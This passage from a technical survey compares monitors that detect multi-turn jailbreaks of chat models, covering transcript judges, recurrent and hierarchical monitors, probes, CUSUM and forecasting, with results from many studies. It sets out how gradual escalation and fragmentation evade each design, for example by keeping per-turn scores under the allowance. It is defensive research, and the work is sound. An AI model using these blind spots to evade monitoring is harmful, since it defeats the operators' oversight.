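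Developers can also train a classifier against a particular attack once they know about it. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Fable 5 returned to service in July with a new classifier that blocked one reported bypass in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only the technique that led to US export controls on the model, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier blocks others.

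By September the filters on Fable 5.1 caused fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says the company kept a wider safety margin in cybersecurity because the model had become more capable there, and that the classifiers would still block some harmless uses. The current public version, Fable 5.2, came out on 9 November with filters for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that organizations with a legitimate need can apply for Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model. Checking who the user is gives the company information that no classifier can find in a single message.

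Three weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He said they were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). It is unclear from the quote whether the classifiers were missing too many harmful requests or stopping too many harmless ones. The first seems more likely, because a missed request does more damage when the model is more capable, while a false alarm is about as annoying as before.

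## Monitors that read the whole conversation

A trajectory-level monitor judges how a conversation has developed, using either the full text or a stored summary. When it scores the last request in the letter to the neighbour, it can also consider the previous seven. It still needs a standard to compare the requests with.

### What to compare a turn with

A monitor that compares each turn with the previous one misses slow changes, as the observer in the jar model did when the benchmark was always the last estimate. Comparing each turn with the opening avoids this problem but requires a way to measure how far the conversation has moved.

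Monitors have no ready-made scale of hostility. The easiest substitute is to measure how much the subject and wording have changed, but a session that moves from soup to tax returns changes far more than one that stays on the same letter as it grows more hostile. A threshold low enough to flag the letter would also flag many innocent changes of topic. The comparison also fails when a conversation starts close to the limit, because one small step is enough to cross it.

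The monitor can also compare the conversation with the refusal policy, which stays the same whatever the topic. This needs a judge that understands the operator's policy, and AI judges may not apply it. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini et al., 2026) tested 13 models as judges of safety. The models could learn from new information, but they rarely changed their verdicts when the context or the definition of safety conflicted with their built-in assumptions. For example, if a company that serves locksmiths writes a policy allowing questions about opening locks, its judge might still flag them.

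### AI judges that reread the transcript

The most direct design is to give a language model the full transcript after every turn and ask for a verdict. *Jagged Judges* (2026), for example, has the judge label the final reply as safe or unsafe, or rate it from 1 to 5. It tells the judge that a harmless-looking reply may be harmful after escalation, but also that the conversation is an attack test. A monitor in everyday use wouldn't have that hint, so judges may do better in tests like this than in practice.

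The judge has to reread the whole conversation after every turn. If each turn adds 300 tokens, it reads 10,800 tokens over an eight-turn session and 382,500 over a 50-turn session. A monitor that reads each turn only once would read 2,400 and 15,000 tokens, respectively. An operator can avoid much of the repeated work by storing the judge's intermediate calculations, but has to keep them for every open conversation.

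The performance of transcript judges depends heavily on the test. In *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 caught 78.3% of harmful conversations and flagged 5.8% of harmless ones. In *One Turn Too Late*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.2 blocked 21% of harmful dialogues and 17% of harmless ones, so a block was very weak evidence that a dialogue was harmful.

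Many of the harmful conversations in the first test contain a plainly harmful request. In the second test, each question in a harmful dialogue looks innocent, and the harmless dialogues use the same technical vocabulary. Transcript judges seem fairly good at finding a plainly harmful request and much worse at working out that several innocent answers add up to something dangerous. Llama Guard also received the full dialogues in the second test and missed 99.8% of the harmful ones, so giving a classifier more text evidently doesn't make it a trajectory-level monitor.

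Some designs break the judge's task into parts. Ma and colleagues have the judge look for role-play, increasingly sensitive topics, and earlier turns that build toward a harmful goal. A second component checks each reply after the user has received it. Its verdict affects the next turn, which is too late if the reply completes the harm. *TRACE* (2026) describes a model that rereads the dialogue for cues, scores two competing hypotheses about it, and answers according to the intent it has inferred.

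*Cognitive Firewall* (2026) uses separate checks for intent, context and consistency before the chat model receives a message, and a fourth check on the reply. Any one of them can block the exchange, so reassuring evidence on one point is less likely to cancel out a warning on another. However, false alarms add up. If each check wrongly blocked 2% of harmless exchanges and the errors were independent, the system would block about 8% of them.

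A judge can warn the chat model instead of blocking the conversation. In *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025), a small model reads the dialogue and adds a warning to the user's message when it finds a risk, leaving the chat model to decide how to answer. This reduced the success rate of multi-turn attacks by 51.2%. A false alarm does less damage than a mistaken block because the chat model can still help.

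### DeepContext: carrying a state forward

A monitor can avoid rereading by keeping a compact record of the conversation. In February 2026, Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *DeepContext*, described a monitor of this kind. A small language model converts each user message into a list of numbers, giving extra weight to words that matter for safety. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, combines this list with a stored state of 2,048 numbers from the previous turn. It updates the state with the formula

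*hₜ* = (1 − *zₜ*)*hₜ*₋₁ + *zₜh̃ₜ*.

Here *hₜ* is the state after turn *t*, and *h̃ₜ* is a proposed new state calculated from the latest message and the old state. The value *zₜ*, between 0 and 1, determines how much of the old state to replace. The network calculates a separate *z* for each number in the state at every turn.

The formula has the same form as the moving benchmark in the model of the jar experiments, with *z* in place of *λ*. By the eighth turn, a warning sign from the second would keep less than 2% of its weight if *z* were always 0.5, and 53% if *z* were always 0.1. But the network learns from its training examples when *z* should be high or low, so it can in principle keep a warning sign through several turns of small talk.

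A final classifier combines the state with the latest message and gives a probability of harm after every turn. Because the latest message is a separate input, a blatant request can raise an alarm immediately. On a test of single harmful requests, DeepContext caught every one, with a precision (the share of alarms that were correct) of 0.95.

The main test used 210 harmful and 800 harmless conversations. DeepContext caught 83% of the harmful ones with a precision of 0.86, which gives an F1 of 0.84. These figures imply about 28 false alarms, or 3.5% of the harmless conversations. The best of the nine alternatives had an F1 of 0.67. DeepContext took 19 milliseconds per turn, compared with 125 for Granite Guardian, a much larger model from IBM. (Elsewhere the paper gives Granite Guardian's time as 1,430 milliseconds, without explaining the difference.)

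The alarm came after 4.24 turns on average. That is early for the median attack in this test, which had seven turns, but it could be too late for attacks like Cisco's, which succeeded within five. The harmless conversations had a median of only four turns, so the difference in length may explain part of the network's performance.

DeepContext sometimes raised false alarms on function calling, where a model sends instructions to other software, apparently because complex technical instructions resemble malicious code. Its errors are also hard to investigate because its stored state is 2,048 numbers, and a reviewer can't tell from them which message caused the alarm. All four researchers work at Highflame, the company developing the monitor. Outsiders can't fully repeat the work because the complete training data is proprietary.

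### Encoding messages before relating them

Hu and colleagues' June 2026 monitor keeps more detail than DeepContext. It reads up to 256 tokens from each of the latest 24 messages (12 turns). A language model encodes each message separately, producing one summary vector for the message and one vector for each token. A second network relates the summaries to each other and can also use the individual token vectors. It then outputs one probability for the whole conversation.

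This hierarchy saves a lot of computation. In standard attention, every token interacts with every other, so joining all 24 messages into one text of 6,144 tokens would require about 38 million interactions per layer. Encoding them separately requires about 1.6 million. The second network adds relatively little because it works mostly with the summaries.

Hu and colleagues tested the monitor on 14,038 conversations, 5,856 of them harmful. It caught 92.1% of the harmful conversations and flagged 2.8% of the harmless ones, for an F1 of 0.939. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest judge in the comparison, had an F1 of 0.869 and about twice as many false alarms.

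The most useful results come from versions with parts removed. When the second network could relate the message summaries but not look back at the words, it caught almost as many harmful conversations as the full version (90.8%), but false alarms rose to 5.1%. When it could look at the words but not relate the summaries, false alarms stayed at 3.0%, but it caught only 78.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute the extra false alarms to harmless instructional conversations, which can have the same overall pattern as escalation. A student learning chemistry, for example, also asks increasingly specific questions. The pattern helps a monitor find escalation, but the monitor also needs the content to distinguish escalation from harmless instruction.

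The length limits are a clear weakness because the monitor loses the first eight turns of a 20-turn conversation and can lose the end of any long message. It also decides without the chat model's latest reply, so it can't detect whether the model has just refused or complied.

Judging from the descriptions of the test data, only about a third of the harmful conversations clearly involve gradual escalation. The others include fragmentation, role-play and single harmful requests inserted into innocent conversations, and the main results don't separate them. They also don't show how often the monitor would raise false alarms if an operator ran it after every turn. The 2.8% is for one verdict per conversation, and repeated verdicts would give each harmless conversation more chances to set off an alarm. All four researchers work at the security company Zscaler.

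### TurnGate: would this reply complete the harm?

TurnGate, the monitor that Shen and colleagues built, receives the conversation so far, the latest request and the chat model's proposed reply, then decides whether to deliver or block the reply. Including the reply matters because the same request can be safe or dangerous depending on the answer. If the chat model responds with general advice, there may be nothing to block.

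The decision depends on whether the user would now have enough information to cause harm. For a harmful goal *g*, let *xₜ* be everything up to and including the proposed reply at turn *t*. Suff(*xₜ*, *g*) is 1 if this would be enough for a capable person to carry out the goal, and 0 if it wouldn't. The turn to block is

*c* = min{*t* : Suff(*xₜ*, *g*) = 1},

the first turn at which the information becomes sufficient. In the letter to the neighbour, this might be the seventh turn, when the model adds the deadline, or the eighth, when it adds the closing sentence. The standard stays fixed throughout the conversation, and it works for fragmentation as well as escalation, because it doesn't require each turn to be worse than the last.

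The user's goal is hidden from the monitor, so the monitor has to learn from examples. Shen and colleagues had an automated attacker pursue harmful goals in chemistry and cybersecurity, and an AI evaluator marked the turn at which the attacker had enough information to achieve the goal. They produced 8,000 harmful dialogues this way and 8,000 harmless ones on similar subjects. They first trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to reproduce the correct decision at each turn. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for blocking at exactly the right turn and penalize it for missing that turn, blocking too early or blocking a harmless dialogue.

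TurnGate blocked 41.4% of harmful dialogues at the right turn, blocked 40.9% too early, and missed 17.7%. It also blocked 16.6% of harmless dialogues. Without the second stage of training, it missed 37.9% of harmful dialogues and still blocked 16.0% of harmless ones.

An early block prevents the harm as well as a timely one, but Shen and colleagues penalize it because the conversation up to that point could equally have come from an innocent user. The 16.6% rate is a better measure of the effect on real innocent users. It is high, but it comes from dialogues chosen to resemble harmful ones, and the rate in ordinary traffic would probably be much lower.

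TurnGate did worse on subjects it wasn't trained on. A version trained only on chemistry missed 50.3% of harmful dialogues about cybersecurity, compared with 20.8% for one trained on cybersecurity. TurnGate also failed more often against repeated attempts. In live tests, an automated attacker that could change its approach after each block succeeded in 26% of cases after one round of attempts and in nearly 68% after five.

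A more basic limitation is that sufficiency suits harms that depend on information, such as instructions for making a weapon. It is much harder to apply to a conversation that gradually encourages someone to hurt themselves, because there may be no single reply that completes the harm.

### Forecasting harm before it occurs

A monitor could also try to predict whether a conversation will become harmful. *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (Lin, Qian and colleagues, July 2026) presents RECAST, which estimates how many turns remain before a violation. RECAST needs only the text of the conversation, so it works with chat models whose internals the operator can't inspect.

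RECAST converts each turn into a vector and compares it with two kinds of history. One covers recent turns and the changes between them, and the other stores information from the whole conversation. RECAST combines the two into a risk state, calculates how that state has changed since the previous turn, and feeds the sequence of states and changes to another network. It then outputs four probabilities, one for a violation in one turn, one for two turns, one for three turns, and one for later or never.

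The risk score is the sum of the first three. If RECAST gives them probabilities of 10%, 20% and 25%, the score is 0.55, which is above the threshold of 0.5 and raises an alarm.

RECAST gave early warning of 88.3% of violations, an average of 2.41 turns ahead, and raised false alarms in 12.3% of harmless conversations. In conversations of eight turns or more, the two rates rose to 93.2% and 19.3%. False alarms were also more common for privacy (24.6%) than for misinformation and hate (2.4%), probably because people often have good reasons to ask about other people's information.

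Removing either kind of history made the forecasts worse. Without the recent turns, early warnings fell from 88.3% to 81.3% and false alarms rose to 19.4%. Without the longer history, early warnings fell to 80.8% and false alarms rose to 18.3%. This supports using both a comparison with recent turns and a longer view.

The live tests were less encouraging. Across three chat models and four attack methods, RECAST reduced the average attack success rate from 71.5% to 45.9%, so nearly two-thirds of the attacks that would have succeeded without it still did. The defense by Ma and colleagues did about as well, at 45.7%, without any training. Unfamiliar attack methods explain at most part of the gap between these results and the 88.3%, because even with a method from RECAST's training data, attacks on GPT-4o still succeeded 47.8% of the time, compared with 79.2% without a defense.

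In one example, two conversations began with four turns about preventing car theft, and RECAST gave both a risk score of 0.11 or less. In the fifth turn, one user started to combine the earlier answers into a list of weaknesses, and that conversation's score rose to 0.85. The chat model gave instructions for theft in the sixth turn. RECAST therefore detected the change one turn before the harmful answer, but it had no basis for telling the users apart until one of them changed direction.

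Even a correct forecast is awkward to act on, because the user hasn't yet received anything prohibited and might still stop. An operator can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but this also shortens the warning. When Lin and colleagues raised it from 0.3 to 0.7, the false-alarm rate fell from 18.6% to 9.8%, and the average warning fell from 3.32 turns to 2.07.

### The path through embedding space

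An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings or wording have similar lists. Each list is a point in a space with many dimensions, and a conversation traces a path through these points. *PsychoPass* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) tested whether the shape of this path reveals an attack.

If *v*₁, …, *v_N* are the points for the messages in order, two of the measurements are

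*L* = Σ ‖*vᵢ*₊₁ − *vᵢ*‖ and *D* = ‖*v_N* − *v*₁‖.

The path length *L* is the sum of the distances between neighbouring messages, and *D* is the distance between the first message and the last. The ratio *D*/*L* is close to 1 for a conversation that moves steadily in one direction and close to 0 for one that wanders and ends where it began. Other measurements cover changes in speed and the timing of unusual movements.

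Ozmen and Majumdar ran 7,525 automated escalation attacks on four chat models, and 69.6% succeeded. A simple classifier using the path measurements distinguished successful attacks from failed ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. But the software stopped each attack as soon as it succeeded, after 3.3 turns on average, while failed attacks ran for all eight turns, so the classifier was mostly measuring conversation length. Removing the number of turns from its input made no difference, because longer conversations also have longer paths.

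When Ozmen and Majumdar compared only the first six turns of conversations with at least six turns, the AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. With only the first two turns, it was 0.61, so the classifier does better than guessing very early in a conversation. However, its precision over six turns was only about 0.3.

The comparison also included only successful and failed attacks, with no harmless conversations, so it doesn't show how often the monitor would flag a user who harmlessly changed the subject, such as from cooking to taxes. The measurements don't reflect what the policy allows or forbids, so path shape could at most help decide which conversations deserve a closer look.

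### Reading the chat model's own activations

Probes, such as the one in Anthropic's two-stage filter, take little extra compute because they reuse the chat model's activations. Those activations can also reflect earlier turns, since the model processes the whole conversation before it answers. But the way probes combine scores from different parts of the text causes problems on long inputs.

The simplest probe gives each token a score and takes the average. If a harmful request takes up 90 tokens in a text of 900,000, its scores are only 0.01% of those averaged. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind paper, tested this by placing requests for help with cyberattacks in very long prompts that were mostly computer code. A probe that averaged the scores missed 99.1% of these requests, and one that learned which tokens to weight more heavily still missed 87.9%.

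The researchers calculated a weighted average over every run of ten neighbouring tokens and used the highest result as the score for the whole text, so that harmless text elsewhere couldn't dilute a strong signal. The new probe missed 3.0% of the harmful requests and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts, even though it was trained only on shorter texts. Training an earlier design on long texts lowered the misses to 1.3% but cost 22 times as much.

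Taking the highest score can cause false alarms, because a longer text gives the probe more chances to score high by accident. One version that used the single highest-scoring token for each of its components flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. Averaging the scores of ten tokens makes a single odd word less likely to cause an alarm.

The redesign didn't solve gradual escalation. The new probe missed 26% of multi-turn attacks, although its training had included multi-turn conversations and the attacks eventually became explicit. Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as a judge, missed 13.5%. The probe raised fewer false alarms, flagging 11.5% of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity, compared with 19.7% for the judge. But the percentages suggest that there were only about 61 of these conversations, so the difference may be just five conversations. A ten-token window can find a passage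 that the chat model already represents as dangerous, but it doesn't compare the end of the conversation with the beginning.

Combining the probe with an AI judge worked better than using either alone, though the gain was small compared with the uncertainty in the measurements. The probe settled the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to the judge. This cost about one-fiftieth as much as using Gemini 2.5 Flash for every case. Google DeepMind has used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini.

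*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) examines a detector that uses a different internal signal, the gradient, which indicates how changes to the model's parameters would affect its output. The detector measures how closely a conversation's gradient matches a reference direction for unsafe requests. The paper describes this approach as fragile in multi-turn dialogue. The detector also reads only the user's messages so that it can act before the chat model replies, which means it misses evidence that appears only in the reply.

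### Whether the conversation also sways the judge

A judge that reads the transcript in order sees the same friendly build-up as the chat model, and could become more lenient for the same reasons. Probes may be even more vulnerable, since they rely on the chat model's own activations. If the earlier turns make a request seem innocent to the chat model, the signal a probe detects may be weaker too. *ALTSTEER* found only a small drop in one such signal, but it tested bluntly worded requests after a single harmless exchange.

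The version of the jar experiment proposed earlier for AI judges would show whether a judge is swayed. In the nearest published test, Albrethsen and colleagues gave four AI judges either full transcripts or only the last five turns. Three did better with only the last five turns. Llama Guard's F1 rose from 0.42 to 0.51, GPT-5 nano's from 0.58 to 0.65 and Granite Guardian's from 0.65 to 0.67. The fourth, Qwen3Guard, scored 0.51 both times.

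Albrethsen and colleagues attribute this to dilution, in which harmless text distracts the judge from the harmful part. But a judge that had become more lenient would produce the same result. A typical attack lasts seven turns, so the five-turn version still contained much of the build-up. The test shows that these judges made poor use of the earlier turns, but not why they did.

Shen and colleagues also compared judges given the full dialogue and the proposed reply with judges given only the user's messages.

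| Judge | Harmful missed, full dialogue | Harmless blocked, full dialogue | Harmful missed, user's messages only | Harmless blocked, user's messages only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 71% | 25% | 83% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 72% | 19% | 47% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 79% | 17% | 41% | 35% |

Without the chat model's replies, GPT-5.2 caught 38 percentage points more of the harmful dialogues and blocked 18 points more of the harmless ones, so it became more suspicious overall but also better at telling the two apart. GPT-OSS-120B showed a similar pattern. This may be because a series of calm, helpful replies makes a dangerous conversation look normal. But the two kinds of judge also had different instructions, which could explain the difference. The smallest model also missed more harmful dialogues when it had less text.

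The findings of Alloula and colleagues suggest the opposite. A judge that rarely changes its verdict in response to context should be hard to sway, but it may also be slow to recognize when context has made an ordinary request dangerous. Recognizing such requests is the main reason to give it the conversation.

A judge might also be more lenient toward replies from its own model. *ADVERSA* (2026) had three models rate the same conversations, including ones where they had written the replies. It covered only 15 conversations, too few to show whether the models favored their own answers.

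An operator who wants some protection now could run a second judge that receives only the policy, the latest request and the reply. Earlier turns couldn't influence its verdict, and at a few hundred tokens per turn it would add little to the compute already spent rereading the transcript. It would still miss the letter to the neighbour, so it can only supplement a judge that reads the full transcript.

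## Adding up risk across messages, sessions and accounts

A judge that rereads the transcript has all the evidence but must process a lot of text. Cumulative-risk accounting keeps far less, often a single number per session, which the monitor updates with each new score from a per-message classifier. The extra computation is negligible. How well this works depends on the update formula and on whether the scores contain any evidence to add up.

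Suppose a classifier sees each of the eight requests in the letter to the neighbour along with a few lines of the draft, and scores them 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.36, 0.42, 0.47 and 0.52. (If it saw only a request for a closing sentence, it would have to score that request much lower.) With a message threshold of 0.60, it never raises an alarm.

### Three running totals

The simplest method is to add the scores:

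*Sₜ* = *s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *sₜ*.

If each score were the true probability of harm at that turn, the total would be the expected number of harmful turns. It would also be an upper limit on the probability that at least one turn is harmful. *TRACE* uses this rule to show how small risks add up in long conversations. The letter's total of 2.54 is not a useful limit, because no probability exceeds 1.

The plain sum also penalizes long conversations. A harmless 40-turn session that scores 0.20 on every turn totals 8.0, more than three times the letter's total. Any limit low enough to catch the letter would flag this session by its thirteenth turn.

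A decaying sum reduces the weight of old scores:

*Dₜ* = *δDₜ*₋₁ + *sₜ*,

where *δ* is between 0 and 1. If *δ* is 0.8, a score loses a fifth of its weight each turn and almost 90% after ten turns. A session with a steady score *s* levels off at *s*/(1 − *δ*), so the harmless session approaches 1.0 and stays there however long it lasts. The letter passes a limit of 1.2 at turn 7. This method assumes that old evidence matters less than new evidence. That is reasonable for a user's mood but not for information, since a user who received a dangerous fact thirty turns ago still has it.

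CUSUM, the method that could have flagged Harold Shipman, subtracts an allowance *k* from each score and never lets the total fall below zero:

*Cₜ* = max(0, *Cₜ*₋₁ + *sₜ* − *k*).

It raises an alarm when the total reaches a limit *h*. It assumes that scores average below the allowance in harmless sessions and above it once a session turns harmful. The table shows all three totals for the letter, with an allowance of 0.25.

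| Turn | Score | Plain sum | Decaying sum (*δ* = 0.8) | CUSUM (*k* = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 1.13 | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| 6 | 0.42 | 1.55 | 1.11 | 0.33 |
| 7 | 0.47 | 2.02 | 1.36 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 0.52 | 2.54 | 1.60 | 0.82 |

With a limit of 0.50, CUSUM raises an alarm at turn 7, when the user asks for a deadline and before they request the closing sentence. The sum for the harmless 40-turn session stays at zero because every score is 0.05 below the allowance.

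Averaging the scores would also stop long sessions from building up a high total, but it can't detect the letter. As Corll (2026) points out in *Peak + Accumulation*, a weighted average never exceeds the highest score in it. The letter's highest score is 0.52, so no weights can bring its average to 0.60.

Corll's alternative starts with the highest turn score and adds 0.45 times the share of turns that look suspicious. It also adds bonuses for several kinds of suspicious phrase, for three rising scores in a row and for repeated requests. In the main test, this caught 90.8% of 588 attack sessions and flagged 1.2% of 10,066 harmless ones. However, Corll had assembled nearly all the attacks from phrases in the categories the monitor looks for. On a separate set of conversations with gradual escalation, the monitor caught none, because it scores each turn by searching for fixed text patterns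 and the innocent wording contained none of them.

### Setting the allowance

CUSUM can't detect a session whose scores all stay below the allowance of 0.25. If every turn scores 0.24, the running total will still be zero after a thousand turns.

Lowering the allowance shrinks the blind spot but causes more false alarms. With an allowance of 0.15, the letter sets off the alarm at turn 6, one turn earlier, but the harmless session that scores 0.20 now gains 0.05 per turn and sets it off at turn 10. The nurse whose ordinary vocabulary looks dangerous may set off the alarm even with the higher allowance. If the nurse's messages average 0.30, the total reaches 0.50 after about ten turns.

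Operators therefore need to know how real harmless conversations score. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* reports that thresholds set on synthetic harmless conversations didn't carry over to real ones from WildChat. It also reports that short windows of recent turns separated harmful from harmless conversations better than the full history did, which is some support for letting old evidence decay. Successful escalation was still hard to distinguish from harmless conversation.

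*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested CUSUM as part of a complete monitor. A small network reads the activations of the chat model Qwen2.5-7B and gives each turn a risk score *r*. The monitor converts this to log-odds, ln[*r*/(1 − *r*)], and applies CUSUM with the average log-odds of harmless conversations as the allowance. When the total is close to the limit, another network predicts how the total would change over the next three turns with a hostile user and with a harmless one. If the two predictions differ greatly, the monitor raises an early alarm.

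In the main test, the full monitor caught 88.7% of harmful conversations, an average of 1.11 turns before the model complied, and flagged 7.9% of harmless ones. Without CUSUM, it caught 93.8%, an average of 1.49 turns ahead, but flagged 13.8% of harmless conversations. CUSUM therefore reduced false alarms but made detections fewer and later, as we would expect from a method that usually needs more than one warning sign. The false-alarm rate could be higher in real use, because Yan and colleagues had GPT-4o write the harmless conversations and replaced any in which a safety classifier flagged a turn.

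Their choice of allowance is also risky for long sessions. If the allowance equals the harmless average, nothing pulls the total back down after a random rise, and the floor at zero limits how far it can fall. The total tends to grow with the square root of the number of turns. Sessions in this test averaged roughly five turns, and after 50 turns the total would be about three times as high as after five. An allowance somewhat above the harmless average avoids this.

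The method fails when the scores don't rise during an attack. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) found that its version of CUSUM missed 87.9% of successful attacks, and attributed the misses to users spreading a request over several turns.

### The sequential probability ratio test

The sequential probability ratio test compares two hypotheses, that the session is harmful and that it is harmless. After each turn, it adds the logarithm of how much more likely the new observation *xₜ* is under the first hypothesis than under the second:

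*Lₜ* = *Lₜ*₋₁ + ln[P(*xₜ* | harmful) ÷ P(*xₜ* | harmless)].

The operator chooses two acceptable error rates, *α* for false alarms and *β* for missed harmful sessions. The test raises an alarm when the total reaches ln[(1 − *β*)/*α*] and classifies the session as harmless when it falls to ln[*β*/(1 − *α*)]. If *α* is 0.001 and *β* is 0.10, the upper limit is ln 900, or about 6.8, and the lower limit is about −2.3. A turn that doubles the odds of harm adds ln 2, or about 0.69, so it takes ten such turns to raise an alarm.

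To use the test with a classifier, the operator has to know what share of the classifier's training messages were harmful. The evidence in a score is its log-odds minus the log-odds of harm in the training data. If half of the training messages were harmful, every score below 0.5 counts as evidence that the session is harmless, and the test clears the letter after two requests. If 20% were harmful, the letter's total reaches 4.1 by turn 8, well short of the 6.8 threshold. To catch it, the operator would have to accept false alarms in about 1.5% of harmless sessions. An eight-turn conversation may not contain enough evidence to meet a stricter standard.

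Adding the ratios is also valid only if each turn provides independent evidence, but a classifier tends to repeat its errors, as it does for the nurse. If ten turns that each seem to double the odds contain only five independent pieces of evidence, the test multiplies the odds by 1,024 when it should multiply them by 32. Its alarms then greatly overstate the strength of the evidence.

Even if the error rates are correct, most alarms can be false, as they were for the doctors and police officers. If one session in 10,000 is harmful, only about 8% of the test's alarms are correct.

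Gradual escalation also violates the assumption that a session is either harmful or harmless from beginning to end. A test that clears a session after a harmless opening will miss what comes later. CUSUM, applied to the same log-ratios, solves this by restarting the test whenever the total would drop below zero.

As false alarms become rarer, CUSUM's delay in detecting a change approaches the minimum that any method can achieve at the same false-alarm rate, according to *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026). This result requires knowing the distributions of the observations before and after the change. Nobody knows these exactly for conversations, but a trained network can estimate their ratio.

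*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* applies the idea to false statements within a single reply. It cites a finding that the first token of a false passage is much easier to detect than the rest, with an AUROC near 0.8 compared with about 0.5. A running total like CUSUM adds little when the evidence arrives all at once like this, and is most useful when warning signs are weak and spread over several turns.

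### Topic drift, disclosures and refusals

A monitor can also combine different kinds of evidence. The Conversational Risk Accumulation framework (Mishra et al., July 2026) uses three signals.

The first is topic drift. The monitor converts the user's stated purpose and a summary of the current conversation into embeddings **e**₀ and **e***ₜ*, and calculates

*S*₁(*t*) = 1 − cos(**e**₀, **e***ₜ*).

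This is 0 when the two embeddings point the same way, 1 when they are unrelated and 2 when they are opposite. The stated purpose is a fixed reference.

The second signal, *S*₂, measures how much the model has disclosed. The monitor lists the people, organizations and places in the model's replies, along with the details given about each. A public detail adds 0.05 to the weight and a restricted one adds 0.35. The monitor then multiplies each weight by the square of the share of the profile disclosed so far, because a nearly complete profile is much more revealing than a few scattered facts.

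The third signal, *S*₃, is the decline in refusals. The monitor fits a straight line to the model's refusals over the last six turns, and a downward slope raises the signal.

After rescaling drift and the refusal trend to run from 0 to 1, Mishra and colleagues combine the signals with default weights:

CRA(*t*) = 0.35*S*₁ + 0.45*S*₂ + 0.20*S*₃.

Despite the framework's name, this formula adds three signals within a single turn and doesn't add scores across turns. A session's score is its highest single-turn score. Only the disclosure signal builds up from one turn to the next.

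The framework would probably miss the letter to the neighbour. The conversation stays on one subject, and the replies reveal little about any named person. The model never refuses anything, so there is no decline in refusals to detect, and the rescaled third signal stays at its neutral value of 0.5. Even if drift reached the value for unrelated texts, drift and refusals together would contribute only 0.275, well below the suggested warning level of 0.45.

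The default formula also did poorly in the framework's own tests. Its AUROC was 0.598 on one version of the benchmark and 0.523 on another, barely better than guessing. With a threshold set to catch 90% of harmful sessions, it also flagged two-thirds of the harmless sessions in the first version.

The formula's overall AUROC was 0.598, but its performance varied widely by type of harm. It detected fragmentation and softening refusals almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.985 and 1.000. For users piecing together facts about a person, its AUROC was 0.159, which means it usually ranked harmless sessions as riskier than harmful ones. The harmless sessions of this type were about historical figures such as Marie Curie and contained more recognizable names than the harmful ones, which were about invented people. Counting names is therefore a poor way to judge which disclosures are sensitive.

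Mishra and colleagues also searched for better weights. The best combination put 95% of the weight on the refusal trend and none on drift, which raised the AUROC on the second version to 0.784. But the monitor identifies refusals by searching for keywords, and its labels agreed with those of Llama Guard 3 on only 11.5% of 200 turns, no better than chance. Llama Guard mainly judges whether content is safe, so the two may have measured different things. An operator would still need to check the keyword search against actual refusals before relying on the trend.

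The refusal signal also needs about six turns after refusals begin to decline, which is too slow for attacks like Cisco's. Mishra and colleagues present the weighted sum as a way to see which signals contribute to a result, and use a trained network for detection.

### How THRD combines scores over time

THRD, the June 2026 defense by Ma and colleagues, gives more weight to the conversation's history when the latest request looks mild. One AI judge rates the latest request from 1 to 5, which gives *R*. Another looks for escalation in the conversation so far, and a third checks whether the previous reply may help someone cause harm. The score for the current turn is

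*F* = *R* + [1 − (*R* − 1)/4] × √(*αH*² + *βQ*²).

*H* is a constant *γ* if the second judge found the conversation unsafe at the previous turn, and 0 otherwise. *Q* works the same way for the third judge's verdict on the reply. The weights *α* and *β* set how much *H* and *Q* count. The term in square brackets falls from 1 to 0 as *R* rises from 1 to 5, because a blatant request needs no support from the history.

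THRD adds a penalty when the score has risen over three turns. It answers normally up to a score of 2.0, answers with extra safety instructions up to 3.5, and refuses above that. After one refusal, it refuses everything else in the session.

Suppose *γ* is 2 and *α* and *β* are both 0.5. A request rated 2 gets a normal answer on its own. If both other judges raised a warning at the previous turn, the same request scores 3.5, and a penalty for rising scores would lead to a refusal. As written, the penalty also applies when three scores are equal, so a calm conversation rated 2 throughout could start to receive restricted answers.

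THRD carries forward only the previous turn's two verdicts and keeps no running total. Its longer memory comes from the second judge, which rereads the whole conversation. Removing that judge raised the success rate of attacks on Llama-3-8B from 1.6% to 26.1%. The exact formula mattered much less. When Ma and colleagues tried seven versions against a different attack method, fewer than 2% of attacks succeeded with any of them.

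Ma and colleagues report low overall attack success rates against THRD, between 0.2% and 4.0% across two small chat models and two multi-turn attack methods. More than 70% of the attacks got past the first turn, but THRD caught nearly all of them by the third. However, THRD did much worse in the tests of RECAST described earlier, which used other models and attacks, so its protection may not transfer well. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that it may do worse when users spread their intent over much longer conversations.

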